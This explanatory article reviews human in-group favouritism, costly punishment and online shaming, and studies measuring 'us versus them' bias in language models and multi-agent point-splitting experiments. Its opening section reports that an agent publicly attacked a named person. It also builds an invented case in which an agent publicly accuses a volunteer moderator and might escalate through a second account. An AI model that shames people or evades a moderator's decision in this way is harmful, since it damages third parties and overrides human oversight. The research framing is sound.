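# Group loyalty, punishment and public shaming in language models: learned scripts or goals of their own

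## Human group behaviour and how a model learns from text

A language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of human writing to produce text. In much of that writing, people praise their own group, disparage other groups, scold members who don't conform and name individuals to disgrace them. Researchers have found that language models produce similar text. This behaviour matters more when the model is an agent, meaning that it can act through tools such as a web browser or a publishing account, and at least one agent has publicly attacked a named person. People disagree about whether a model that does this is continuing a pattern learned from human writing or pursuing a goal of its own. Most of the studies of agents are preprints from 2026, several by a single author, so the evidence is preliminary.

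Group loyalty, punishment and public shaming are much better documented in humans than in language models. Psychologists and economists have studied them in people for more than fifty years, and researchers who test models often borrow their study designs.

### Favouritism without a reason

An actor's in-group is the group it counts itself as part of, and any other group is an out-group. In the 1960s, a leading explanation of hostility between the two was that groups come to dislike each other when they compete for something only one can have. Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to see what happened when nothing was at stake. He planned to start with groups that had almost no content and add features until discrimination appeared, but it appeared before he had added any.

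The first participants in Tajfel's experiments were 64 Bristol schoolboys aged fourteen and fifteen, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. They estimated numbers of dots, and the experimenters then split them into groups, supposedly by their scores. A later version used a supposed preference for paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The groups were actually assigned by chance. Each boy then worked alone through a booklet, awarding money to pairs of other boys, never to himself, and knew the recipients only by a code number and a group. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, stress that there was no conflict of interest, no earlier hostility, no contact between the participants and no way to profit from favouritism. They called such groups, which rest only on an arbitrary label, minimal.

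Lumen Learning, in an open psychology textbook, illustrates the typical choice with one allocation. A boy can give 13 points each to a member of his own group and a member of the other, or he can give 8 to his own member and 3 to the outsider. The second option gives both recipients less but puts his own group five points ahead. These numbers are illustrative, but Tajfel, Billig and Bundy reported in 1971 that the clearest influence on the actual awards was the attempt to make the difference between the groups as large as possible, even when that meant giving up other advantages. Profit for the boy's own group also mattered, but the joint profit of everyone had no significant effect.

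Tajfel and Turner also count fairness as an influential strategy, and the boys split the points more or less evenly when both recipients came from the same group. But the favouritism persisted even when the experimenters told participants that they had been assigned to groups by chance, so they had no reason to think that people in their group were like them. In another experiment, Turner had people divide money between themselves and an anonymous other person, and they kept relatively less for themselves when that person was labelled as a member of their own group.

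In 1971 Tajfel and his co-authors discussed a "generic" norm as an explanation for this favouritism: in some societies people learn to treat outsiders worse, and they apply the rule wherever they see a group. By 1979 Tajfel and Turner had proposed social identity theory instead. According to the theory, people want to think well of themselves, and part of their self-image comes from the groups they belong to. They judge a group's worth only relative to other groups, so they look for comparisons that favour their own. Money was the only basis for comparison in the experiment's booklets, which would explain why the boys cared more about getting more than the other group than about getting a larger sum. The theory also allows for members of low-status groups who accept the general view of their group and rate the dominant group above it.

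If the theory is right, discriminating should make people feel better about themselves. Lemyre and Smith (1985) tested this in *Intergroup Discrimination and Self-Esteem in the Minimal Group Paradigm*. Lumen Learning cites their experiment as evidence that self-esteem rises after people have had a chance to put down an out-group.

Gerard and Hoyt argued in 1974 that the boys in these experiments may have had no sense of belonging at all. They may have heard the experimenter talk about groups, guessed what he expected and done it, much as a chatbot can play along with its user. Tajfel and Turner had two replies. First, participants' reports after the sessions showed no shared idea of the obvious way to behave, and the few who guessed the hypothesis did not always follow it. Second, a hint about groups could as easily have prompted fairness, or a joint effort to get the most money from the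 experimenter, so if it reliably produces rivalry, the rivalry still needs explaining. The second reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the boys acted from a motive or a well-learned rule. The self-esteem findings help somewhat with human participants, but nobody has an equally plain way to measure a language model's self-esteem.

### Punishing one's own side

Groups also punish members who break their rules, which is called in-group punishment. Economists study it with the public goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a common fund that benefits everyone, including players who put in nothing. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) added costly punishment to the game, which let a player give up some money to make another player lose money.

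The design had six rounds without punishment followed by six with it, as Sigmund (2007) describes in a review. Contributions fell in the first half and climbed quickly to almost 100% in the second. They rose even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round and the players knew they would never meet again, so a punisher who reformed a free rider was helping strangers. Fehr and Gaechter (2003), in the working-paper version, named negative emotions towards the free riders as the immediate cause of the punishment.

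Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The students played anonymously in fixed groups of four. In every city, some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues called antisocial punishment. The term is also used more broadly for punishing those who contribute much to the group instead of those who contribute little. Antisocial punishment was rare in some cities, but in others high contributors were punished as much as free riders.

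When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 90% of their money in the most cooperative city to 29% in the least. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities). Without punishment, contributions had differed much less between cities. Punishment raised cooperation in eleven cities and made no significant difference in the other five, so the earlier American and Western European results had been a poor guide to the rest of the world.

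Revenge seems to explain much of the antisocial punishment. Players who had been punished in one round handed out more of it in the next, though this effect was clear in only seven of the cities and weaker or absent elsewhere. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that low contributors may resent do-gooders for making them look bad, and that some players may punish anyone who contributes more or less than the others. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people more readily excused tax evasion and fare dodging. These are correlations across a small number of places, but they suggest that whom people punish depends heavily on what they have learned to regard as normal.

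The players in these games were strangers with no group name to defend. When people do have one, they can judge a deviant member more harshly than a deviant outsider, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. A more careful version, in *Evaluations of and reasoning about normative and deviant ingroup and outgroup members* by Abrams, Palmer and colleagues, is that people rate a deviant lower than well-behaved members of the same group, and that this gap is larger when the group is their own. Lumen Learning gives the example of a teammate who does not seem to value the team. The other members disparage that teammate more than they would an opponent with the same attitude.

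People who are loyal to a group may favour it and still judge one of its members harshly. Lewis and Sherman (2010) explain that when a member makes the group look bad, judging that member harshly can restore the group's image, and with it the self-image of the person judging.

### What people gain from shaming online

Public shaming is punishment in front of an audience. The shamer names a person and accuses them of a moral fault to damage their standing. On social media this takes little effort, and the audience can reward the shamer immediately with likes and shares.

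Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested whether social feedback such as likes leads people to express more outrage. They trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage, defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation together with blame or a wish to punish, and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When a user's outraged posts drew twice the usual feedback, their outrage rose by 2–3% on the next day they tweeted. The effect is small and the Twitter data are observational, though two experiments in a simulated Twitter environment supported the same account. Brady and colleagues argue that small daily increases add up over time and across a network. They also found that people follow the norms of their network, and that in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage is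 more common, likes had less influence on whether users expressed it. Outrage is broader than shaming, since people can be outraged at a court ruling, but posts that name a culprit can earn the same rewards.

### How a model picks this up

All of this conduct leaves text behind, and a language model learns from text. Before training, developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by reducing the sum of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the tokens of the training text, where xₜ is the token at position t. Tokens to which the model gave a lower probability add more to this sum. A token with a probability of one half adds about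 0.69, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6.

This procedure can teach a model how groups behave, even though it contains no explicit rules about groups or loyalty. In a forum thread where someone describes a wrong, names the person responsible and asks whether others have had the same trouble, the next posts are somewhat predictable. Some readers are likely to add their own grievances, somebody to demand a resignation, and several to criticise a lone defender. A model that has learned these patterns predicts the thread better than one that has learned only grammar, so training favours them. A model learns in the same way how football supporters write about a rival club and how party members write about a defector. The patterns depend on context, so quarrelsome continuations are more likely after an opening in the style of a quarrel than after one in the style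 of a legal commentary.

The collections also contain accounts of the experiments themselves. Textbook descriptions of Tajfel's booklets are freely available online, so a model's training data may well have included both the procedure of a minimal-group test and its expected result. This makes Gerard and Hoyt's objection harder to dismiss for models than for human participants.

A model that has had only this training is a base model, and it only continues text. Given a request for a letter of complaint, it may write the letter, or it may add three more requests, as if the first were an item in a list. Developers therefore train most models further to follow requests. They train the model on examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its attempts, and adjust it to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. The resulting instruction-tuned model answers in the voice of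 a helpful assistant and refuses to write many things that a base model would, such as open abuse of an ethnic group. Tuning adjusts the base model's existing parameters, so patterns learned earlier can persist and appear when the context prompts them. How much of the group behaviour survives has to be measured for each model.

Many current models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks. The developer scores each whole attempt by its outcome, such as whether software passes its tests, and training makes successful courses of action more likely. This can reward a model for trying another approach after the first has failed, which text prediction alone never does directly.

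An agent is such a model inside a program that keeps calling it. Three additions do most of the work:

- A written description of the agent's character goes at the head of the text that the model receives. If it reads "you have strong opinions and stand up for yourself", the model continues a text about someone of that kind.
- A memory, often no more than a set of files, lets the program save notes and feed them back later. A model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next, but a grievance in the notes will be in front of it again tomorrow.
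- Tools turn text into deeds. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the program carries it out (it sends the email or publishes the post), and the result comes back as more text to continue.

The loop can run for hours without anyone reading the output, so a hostile paragraph naming a real person can reach the public instead of staying in a chat window.

### One post, two explanations

In an invented case, an agent maintains entries in a gardening society's online seed catalogue. Marta, a volunteer moderator, deletes one of its entries as a duplicate. An hour later, the agent posts in the society's forum that Marta threw out careful work without reading it, that she treats other contributors the same way, and that members should ask whether she is fit to run the catalogue.

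The post could come from a social script, which is a familiar sequence of human conduct such as grievance, accusation and call for support. A model can continue a script once a situation resembles its opening. The agent's context held a rejection, a person to blame and an audience, which in human writing often lead to a post much like this one. If so, the sequence is complete once the post is up, and the system need not be tracking whether the entry ever returns.

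The post could also serve a goal of the agent's own, meaning an outcome it pursues across situations, changing its methods when one is blocked. Suppose that goal is to keep the entry in the catalogue. Then the agent made the accusation to put pressure on Marta, and would have sent her a polite note instead if that had seemed more likely to work. If she locked the thread, it would write to the committee or open a second account.

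A learned script and a goal of the model's own would produce the same post, word for word, so the post's angry tone doesn't show which one produced it. Tone misleads readers even when the writer is human. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked authors on Twitter how outraged they were and found that observers consistently read more outrage into the messages than the authors had reported. To tell a script from a goal, a researcher has to change the agent's circumstances and watch what it does next.

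## Sentences about "us" and "them"

A researcher can test a model for group favouritism by starting a sentence with "We are" or "They are" and seeing how the model finishes it. The model doesn't need tools, a memory or a conflict with anyone. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested 77 models this way in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They then changed the text that some of the models learned from and ran the test again. The results of this second test are the main evidence that the favouritism comes from training text.

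### How the test works

Hu and colleagues used "We are" to begin sentences about an in-group and "They are" to begin sentences about an out-group. They gave base models only these two words and let them continue for up to 50 tokens. The researchers discarded fragments and near-repeats, usually 40–70% of the raw output, and kept generating text until they had at least 1,000 usable sentences of each kind from each model. A sentiment classifier, a separate program trained to judge the tone of short texts, then labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

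To compare the two kinds of sentence they used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each of several factors. For positive sentences it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁G + β₂V + β₃L

where p is the probability that a sentence is positive, G is 1 for "We are" and 0 for "They are", V is the variety of its vocabulary and L is its length. The number that matters is e raised to the power β₁. This is the odds ratio between "We are" and "They are" sentences of the same length and variety. A second regression did the same for negative sentences, with G set to 1 for "They are".

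All of Hu and colleagues' "more likely" figures are changes in odds. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences of each kind, and the classifier marks 400 of the "We are" sentences and 250 of the "They are" sentences as positive. The odds of a positive sentence are 400 to 600 (about 0.67) for "We are" and 250 to 750 (about 0.33) for "They are". Leaving aside the adjustments for length and variety, the odds ratio is 2, so they would report that in-group sentences were 100% more likely to be positive. The share of positive sentences is only 60% higher for the in-group, at 40% compared with 25%.

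### The gap in models and in web text

Of the 77 models, 56 could continue the two-word prompts without added context. Hu and colleagues pooled these models' sentences and found that in-group sentences were 93% more likely to be positive than out-group sentences, which they call ingroup solidarity. Out-group sentences were 115% more likely to be negative, which they call outgroup hostility. Only four of the 56 models showed no ingroup solidarity, and only six showed no outgroup hostility. Larger models did not praise the in-group more than smaller models in the same family, and they were only very slightly more hostile to the out-group.

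"Hostility" is a strong word for what the classifier detected, because the models wrote positive sentences about "them" more often than negative ones. In the fuller tables of the preprint that Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) posted under the same title, the totals work out at 32% positive and about 22% negative for "They are" sentences, compared with 48% positive and 12% negative for "We are" sentences.

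A model with a high odds ratio can write less hostile text than one with a low ratio. For Gemma-7B, a base model from Google, the ratio for negative out-group sentences was 8.42, among the highest in the preprint. The smallest GPT-2 model had a ratio of 2.34, but 275 of its 1,000 "They are" sentences were negative, compared with 147 of Gemma's. Gemma's ratio is higher because it wrote only 20 negative "We are" sentences, while GPT-2 wrote 139.

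For comparison, the researchers applied the same procedure to human-written sentences with the same openings, taken from four collections of web text that developers use for training. In this human text, in-group sentences were 68% more likely to be positive, and out-group sentences were 70% more likely to be negative. The pooled gap was therefore somewhat wider in the models than in human text. Individually, 44 models did not differ significantly from the human average in solidarity, and 42 did not differ significantly in hostility. With 2,000 sentences per model, though, the test could easily miss modest differences.

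Some of the gap may have little to do with group loyalty. Companies introduce themselves online in sentences that start with "We are", and "they" may refer to products or symptoms, such as shoes or side effects. Hu and colleagues found that the two openings led to different topics. But when they adjusted for topic in 51 models, 44 still showed solidarity and 37 still showed hostility, with odds ratios averaging a little over 2. They also tried openings that named a group, such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", on the smallest GPT-2 model, and the results were much the same. Those two openings name the same group and differ in whether the speaker belongs to it, so the tone seems to depend on the speaker's position as well as any opinion of the group.

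### Changing the text

A resemblance between models and web text doesn't show how a model acquired the pattern. The cleanest test would be to train one model on ordinary text and another on text free of group bias, but training from scratch costs too much. Hu and colleagues instead took existing models and trained them further (fine-tuning) on tweets by US Republicans or Democrats. They did this with all their models from three families, GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ.

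Before this fine-tuning, in-group sentences from these models were 86% more likely to be positive and out-group sentences were 83% more likely to be negative. After fine-tuning, the figures were 361% and 550%. A small GPT-2 model trained on the Republican tweets wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." The version trained on Democratic tweets wrote "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters." Fine-tuning made both in-group and out-group sentences less likely to be positive, but it affected out-group sentences more.

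This could have been an effect of political tweets in general, which are often angry. So the researchers fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on seven versions of the data. One contained all the tweets. For the other six, they removed half or all of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both. They found these sentences with a list of "we" and "they" words and a sentiment dictionary.

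Removing half of the sentences lowered the bias only slightly. Removing all the praise for "us" or all the attacks on "them" lowered it further. When the researchers removed both, the bias returned to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it, and ingroup solidarity almost disappeared. The remaining tweets were still by partisans about politics, so the praise and attacks must have caused most of the increase in bias.

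This is good evidence of learning, because the researchers changed the text and the model's sentences changed with it. But it comes from one model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The sentences they removed were also very similar to the ones the test asks for, so the experiment can't show whether the same filtering would change how a model treats a group in other tasks. The experiment concerns text added after the main training, so the idea that the original bias came from web text is an inference from the human baseline, though a reasonable one. The commentary *Large language models act as if they are part of a group* makes the same inference, on the grounds that a model trained to predict human writing will probably absorb the prejudices in it.

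### Models trained to follow requests

Most people use instruction-tuned models, and the simple form of the test doesn't work on many of them. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the opening words, it typically replied that the message seemed to have been cut off. When they asked it to finish the sentence, it kept writing that "we" were ready to tackle any challenge. They got more varied answers by placing a random sentence from the web before the request.

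The gaps were smaller under this longer prompt. Most odds ratios were below 2, and several were not statistically significant. GPT-4 had almost no gap, with ratios of 1.04 for solidarity and 1.00 for hostility in the preprint's tables. The smallest Llama 2 chat model still favoured "us", with a solidarity ratio of 1.37, but its hostility ratio of 0.79 was not significantly different from 1.

Part of this improvement may come from the prompt. Among the few models that could handle both versions, the gaps were smaller with the longer prompt for Jurassic-2 Jumbo Instruct but larger for Google's text-bison. Comparisons within model families show the effect of tuning more clearly. Training on examples of requests and answers reduced outgroup hostility but not ingroup solidarity. Further tuning on people's ratings of answers was associated with lower levels of both, but the models tuned this way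 received the longer prompt and their base versions did not.

The gap also appears in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues searched two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots for sentences with the same two openings and found about 25,000. In the models' writing, in-group sentences were 80% more likely to be positive and out-group sentences were 57% more likely to be negative. The users' figures were 86% and 158%, so people were a good deal harsher about "them" than the chatbots were. The models may have been following the users' tone. They also write a great deal on request, and a company profile will contain flattering "We are" sentences whether a person or a model writes it.

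### Later models

The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. The closest replication on newer models is a 2025 preprint by Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*. They collected "We are" and "They are" sentences from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Meta's LLaMA-3.1, xAI's Grok-3.0, Google's Gemma-2.0 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-3.1. All five models showed ingroup solidarity, and all but DeepSeek showed outgroup hostility. Solidarity was generally stronger than hostility.

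Prama and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each sentence from 0 to 100, so their results can't be compared with Hu's odds ratios to see whether the bias has grown or shrunk. GPT-4.1 had also written some of the sentences itself, and its scores differed from human scores by 12.6 points on average. Comparisons within the study are more useful. The overall bias rose when the researchers told a model to write as a conservative or a liberal. The conservative characters were more hostile to the out-group, and the liberal ones were warmer towards the in-group.

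*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), also a preprint, reports something similar for GPT-5.1, the newest model named in any of these tests. Models read briefing material and then answered survey questions as Republicans or Democrats. GPT-5.1's answers matched a stereotype of partisans hostile to the other party, while those of Google's Gemini matched a stereotype of partisans who favour their own. In both cases the stereotype overrode the briefing. A written description of an agent's character could also bring out such stereotypes, even if the underlying model is fairly even-handed by default.

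The pattern also appears in Mandarin. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns and Social Groups*, ran the test on ten Chinese models and found a gap in nearly all of them. Many of the odds ratios were small, between 1.0 and 1.2. A ratio of 1.2 would raise a share of 25% to just under 29%. The base models were more negative about "them" than positive about "us", and the instruction-tuned models often had smaller gaps.

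Developers can reduce the bias with more training. Prama and colleagues used pairs of balanced and biased judgments to train models towards the balanced ones, which cut the difference in sentiment by up to 69%. Removing the bias from a finished model is harder. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, searched two GPT-2 models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B for the connections that contribute most to the bias. They replaced the signals on the top 1% of these connections with signals from an altered prompt. This lowered the bias score in Llama-3 by 36%, compared with 10% for randomly chosen connections.

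The models also got worse at judging grammar, completing everyday descriptions and predicting ordinary text, so some of the fall in bias may come from general damage to the models. After Llama-2 was fine-tuned on Shakespeare, which has nothing to do with the test, only 2% of its top in-group connections were the same as before. This preprint covers only four fairly old models, but its results show no sign of a separate part that produces favouritism and could be removed.

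### From tone to conduct

Sentiment would be a poor measure of hostility even if it were measured perfectly. In Hu's study, the classifier gave the same negative label to one model's apology, "We are also sorry for all the inconvenience this has caused to you", and another model's obscene insult. Liu and colleagues point out that criticism of a policy is negative but may be harmless, and that a patronising compliment to women is positive but can do harm. They therefore also scored how rude or disrespectful each sentence was. Differences on that score were more likely to remain after instruction tuning than differences in sentiment, so a model can become more pleasant in tone while keeping some of its bias.

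A model can also describe favouritism without favouring any group itself. The preprint *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025) varied the group membership of a person having an experience and a person perceiving it. Llama-3.1-8B predicted more intense emotion when both belonged to the same group. People often do feel less for outsiders, so this prediction may be fair. The sentence test has the same problem, since a model that continues "They are" in the voice of an angry partisan may be imitating one accurately.

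It is also unclear whom "we" refers to. A base model has no group membership that lasts from one sentence to the next, and the small GPT-2 model wrote as a Republican or a Democrat depending on which tweets it had been given. Prama and colleagues (2026) state that their term "us-vs.-them bias" refers to differences in output and does not imply that a model has a social identity.

Finally, a model's sentence completions have no consequences for anyone, whereas Tajfel's schoolboys were handing out money. A model that writes coldly about "them" might still divide money evenly, and GPT-4, which showed no gap between its "us" and "them" sentences in this test, might divide it unevenly. Finding out requires an experiment in which the model has something to give away.

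## Agents sorted into arbitrary groups

Language-model agents with points to share often favour their own group, even when the group is only an arbitrary label. The most detailed evidence comes from Yujiao Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, a single-author preprint from October 2026. Chen separated two possible sources of this favouritism, the label itself and what the agents had seen group members do. The label accounted for most of the favouritism when agents lost nothing by giving points away, but observed behaviour accounted for most of it when they could keep points for themselves. Agents that had watched their own group favour the other group then favoured the other group too.

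### Ten rounds, then a single choice

Each society in the main experiments had eight agents in two groups, with names such as Blue and Gold or Circle and Square. Chen reshuffled the names for every society so that no name could acquire a meaning. Agents were identified to one another only by handles, A1 to A8. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between two others, one from its own group and one from the other. The program then added each division to the logs of the agents involved. A line in a Gold agent's log might record that A7, from Blue, gave it 4 points and gave 6 to A2, also from Blue. After ten rounds, an agent's log, or history, contained about thirty events.

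Each agent then made a series of one-shot choices, each in a separate call to the model with no memory of the others. Chen arranged the conditions in pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the prompt showed group labels or included the log. Chen ran the experiment on fifteen OpenAI models, from the very small gpt-4.1-nano to the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and repeated six of the tests on three of Anthropic's Claude models. The runs totaled about 4,400 societies and 3.3 million calls, but any one figure for a model usually comes from only four to eight societies.

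Chen measures favouritism, F, as the points an agent gives to the in-group candidate minus the points it gives to the out-group candidate. It can range from −10 to 10. Two differences separate the label from the history:

label effect = F(label, no history) − F(no label, no history)

history effect = F(label, history) − F(label, no history)

An agent with neither a label nor a history can't tell which candidate belongs to its own group, so the baseline in the first line should be close to zero. The two effects add up to the favouritism of an agent with both a label and a history, minus that baseline.

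### When giving costs something

Chen ran the choices in two versions. In one, the agent splits all ten points between the two candidates, and Chen tells it in the prompt that it will receive nothing whatever it chooses. In the other, the agent can also keep points for itself.

For gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the label effect in the free version was 6.23 points. If the baseline is zero, the agent gave about 8.1 points to the in-group candidate and 1.9 to the outsider, knowing only their group names. The history effect was just 0.42 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the costly version, the label effect was 1.84 points and the history effect was 3.77. The two effects add up to fairly similar totals, 6.65 points in the free version and 5.61 in the costly version, but the label accounts for 94% of the total in the free version and only a third in the costly one.

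Most of the other models followed the same pattern. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points in the free version. In the costly version, where they could keep points, the effect fell for all twelve, from a median of about 6 to about 2. Thirteen models had a positive history effect in the costly version, and for eleven of them it was between about 3.5 and 8 points. The change was especially large for gpt-5.6-terra, whose label effect fell from 9.57 to 2.25 while its history effect rose from 0.43 to 7.75.

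Chen changed the prompt one phrase at a time to find out why the label had such a strong effect in the free version. More than half of the original replies gave all ten points to one candidate. Deleting the sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing cut this to a quarter, and adding the option to keep points cut it to zero. Chen's explanation is that a free split encourages the model to act out its group membership, and that the model mostly stops doing so when favoring a candidate means giving up points.

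Chen therefore treats the large label effect as mostly an artefact of free giving, which is a useful warning for anyone designing experiments with models. But Tajfel's schoolboys were also dividing money they couldn't keep, so the free version is the closer match to the human experiment. The drop in the costly version doesn't show that models care less about labels than people do.

F also mixes favouritism with generosity. On all but two of the OpenAI models, agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, and agents with one kept at most 2.8. Suppose an agent always gives its own group three quarters of whatever it gives away. If a history only made it give away 8 points instead of 4, F would rise from 2 to 4, and that rise would count as a history effect. Greater generosity may therefore account for some of the measured history effect. Lower generosity may account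 for some of the fall in the label effect, since an agent that keeps half its points has fewer left to divide unequally. Generosity can't be the whole explanation, though, because several models with a history gave points only to their own group.

Chen attributes the tiny history effect in the free version to a ceiling, since the models already gave 80–100% of the points to the in-group when they had only the label. This explanation fits gpt-5.6-terra, whose favouritism had almost no room to rise. It fits gpt-4.1-mini less well, because its favouritism could still have risen by nearly four points.

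### More rounds, newcomers and other wordings

The history effect grew as Chen raised the number of rounds from 0 to 20, and then levelled off. In two of the GPT-5.6 models it reached its maximum after two rounds, while in gpt-4.1 and o3 it was still growing after ten. The label effect, which Chen measured without the log, stayed flat. The history effect fell from 5.95 points with two agents in each group to 3.49 with nine.

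The favouritism also extended to agents with no record. Chen introduced two newcomers, one with each group's label, and stated in the log that neither had interacted with anyone yet. Having a history raised gpt-4.1-mini's favouritism between the newcomers by 3.49 points, almost as much as between familiar peers.

The results are sensitive to wording, especially on smaller models. Chen tried four versions of the prompt, including one in plain prose, one in a compressed format and one that said "team" instead of "group". The plain prose version reduced gpt-4.1-mini's history effect from 3.77 to −0.10, so the example above depends on one particular prompt. Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for nine stronger models, which had a history effect above 2 points under every wording. In the free version, the label effect moved by 3 to 5 points between wordings, and the word "team" pushed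 two models to the maximum of 10.

### The same peers under new names

An agent may keep favouring its own group after the experimenter hides the labels. It may be recognising individual peers rather than showing a lasting group bias, because the log still records which group each handle, such as A3, belonged to. Chen tested this by giving the two candidates new random handles and leaving the old ones in the log. With the labels hidden, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 points to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

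When the group labels were visible, giving candidates new handles made almost no difference on eleven models and changed the result by at most 1.4 points on the others. So the agent needs some link between a candidate and the behaviour it has observed, and either a familiar handle or a group label is enough.

### Histories written by the experimenter

In live play the agents create their own histories, so two models may differ because they respond differently to the same history or because they produced different histories. Chen removed this ambiguity with prepared histories, which are records of past behaviour written by the experimenter. In the history Chen calls polarized, each group follows a tribal norm, a rule that members favour their own group and treat outsiders worse. Others show everyone splitting evenly, or the agent's own group favouring the other group. A further version keeps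 the polarized pattern but makes the in-group candidate stingy towards the agent and the out-group candidate generous.

The table reports favouritism for seven of the eighteen models in the costly version. The labels were hidden when the agent chose, so it had to identify the candidates from its log.

| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
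|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

After an even-handed history, no model showed more than 1.6 points of favouritism. When the agent's own group had favoured the other side in the history, all eighteen models favoured the out-group candidate. These results are strong evidence against a large, fixed preference for one's own group, but some models still showed a little favouritism, so they may have a slight preference.

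An evaluation that only had GPT-6 Astra agents play with one another would have missed the model's group bias. In live play, it split the points 5/5 in 590 of 592 replies, but every agent in its society began with an even split, so the log never contained anything else. When Chen gave it a prepared, polarized history, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. It responded mainly to the other agents' choices. A log showing only those produced 5.0 points of favouritism, while a log showing only its own past choices produced 0.2.

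Claude Opus 5.5 also split evenly in live play, but it responded differently to the prepared histories, following its group when the group was generous to outsiders (−3.23) and barely following when the group favoured itself (0.83). Chen suggests that the model has a built-in reluctance to favour its own side, which limits how far it conforms. Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, had no such limit. The Claude results come from eight societies per condition, and Chen didn't run Anthropic's most capable model.

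### Conformity, repayment and changing sides

Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do, that they extend this to strangers based on labels, and that an individual's record can override it. The eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider over the stingy insider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider.

"Conformity" may not describe all of this behaviour. In a polarized history, the in-group candidate has usually treated the agent well, so an agent that repays kindness would also favour its own group. Two results suggest that repayment doesn't explain the whole effect. Most models favoured the insider by about 5 points even when the log contained only their own past choices and nothing they had received. The history effect also extended to newcomers, whom the agent had no reason to repay. But on gpt-5.6-terra, a stingy insider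 and a generous outsider produced almost the same reversal as a whole group that favoured the other side, so repayment probably explains much of the effect on the strongest models.

Chen also tested how agents react to betrayal and scandal inside the group, and to a chance to leave it. In the experiment on leaving, three groups of four had unequal public wealth, and every agent was offered the chance to switch groups for free and keep its own wealth. No agent accepted on eight of the OpenAI models, and at most 10% did on six more. The poor agents who stayed mostly explained that their group had repaid their support, so their reason for staying may not have been loyalty.

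The agents' behaviour after changing groups is harder to reconcile with loyalty. Chen gave agents prepared continuations in which they had joined another group, then had them divide points between two strangers, one with the old label and one with the new. On 14 of 15 models, the agents favoured the stranger with the new label. On three of those models, 79–89% of agents still said they preferred their old group, so a questionnaire alone would have been misleading.

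### Studies that found a group bias

Other researchers have observed similar behaviour and interpreted it as group bias. Messi Lee, an independent researcher, posted two single-author preprints on the subject in 2026. One of them, *Toward a social psychology of AI*, repeats the minimal-group experiment with agents. According to Chen, the agents favoured their in-group when they divided points only once and had nothing to lose by it. Chen also found a large label effect in that situation, so the two results are consistent. Lee and Chen disagree about how far such a result applies to agents that have something to lose or a history together.

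Lee's other preprint, *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (2026), followed agents over a much longer period. It placed twenty agents in two groups, Kappa and Tilon, and ran each simulation for 500 turns. On every turn, the program paired one agent with a random partner, and the agent chose to compliment, cooperate, stay neutral, gossip, criticise or offer an alliance. Fixed rules then changed the trust scores between agents, which started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a compliment raised trust by 0.15 in both directions, and a neutral reply changed nothing.

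When the prompt hid the partner's group, trust in the in-group and the out-group stayed nearly equal. When the prompt showed the groups, agents on all six models ended up trusting their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100. In two consecutive turns, a Kappa agent with the personality "diplomatic and fair" met a Tilon and then another Kappa, both with a trust score of 0.50. It greeted the Tilon neutrally and complimented the Kappa.

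When the labels became visible, the agents withheld warmth from outsiders, but criticism and gossip did not increase. Lee makes the useful point that counting each type of action would miss this bias, because an auditor also has to check who received each action. Chen cites the study as an example of mistaking recognition of individuals for hidden group bias, but that criticism seems misplaced, since Lee found no bias when the labels were hidden.

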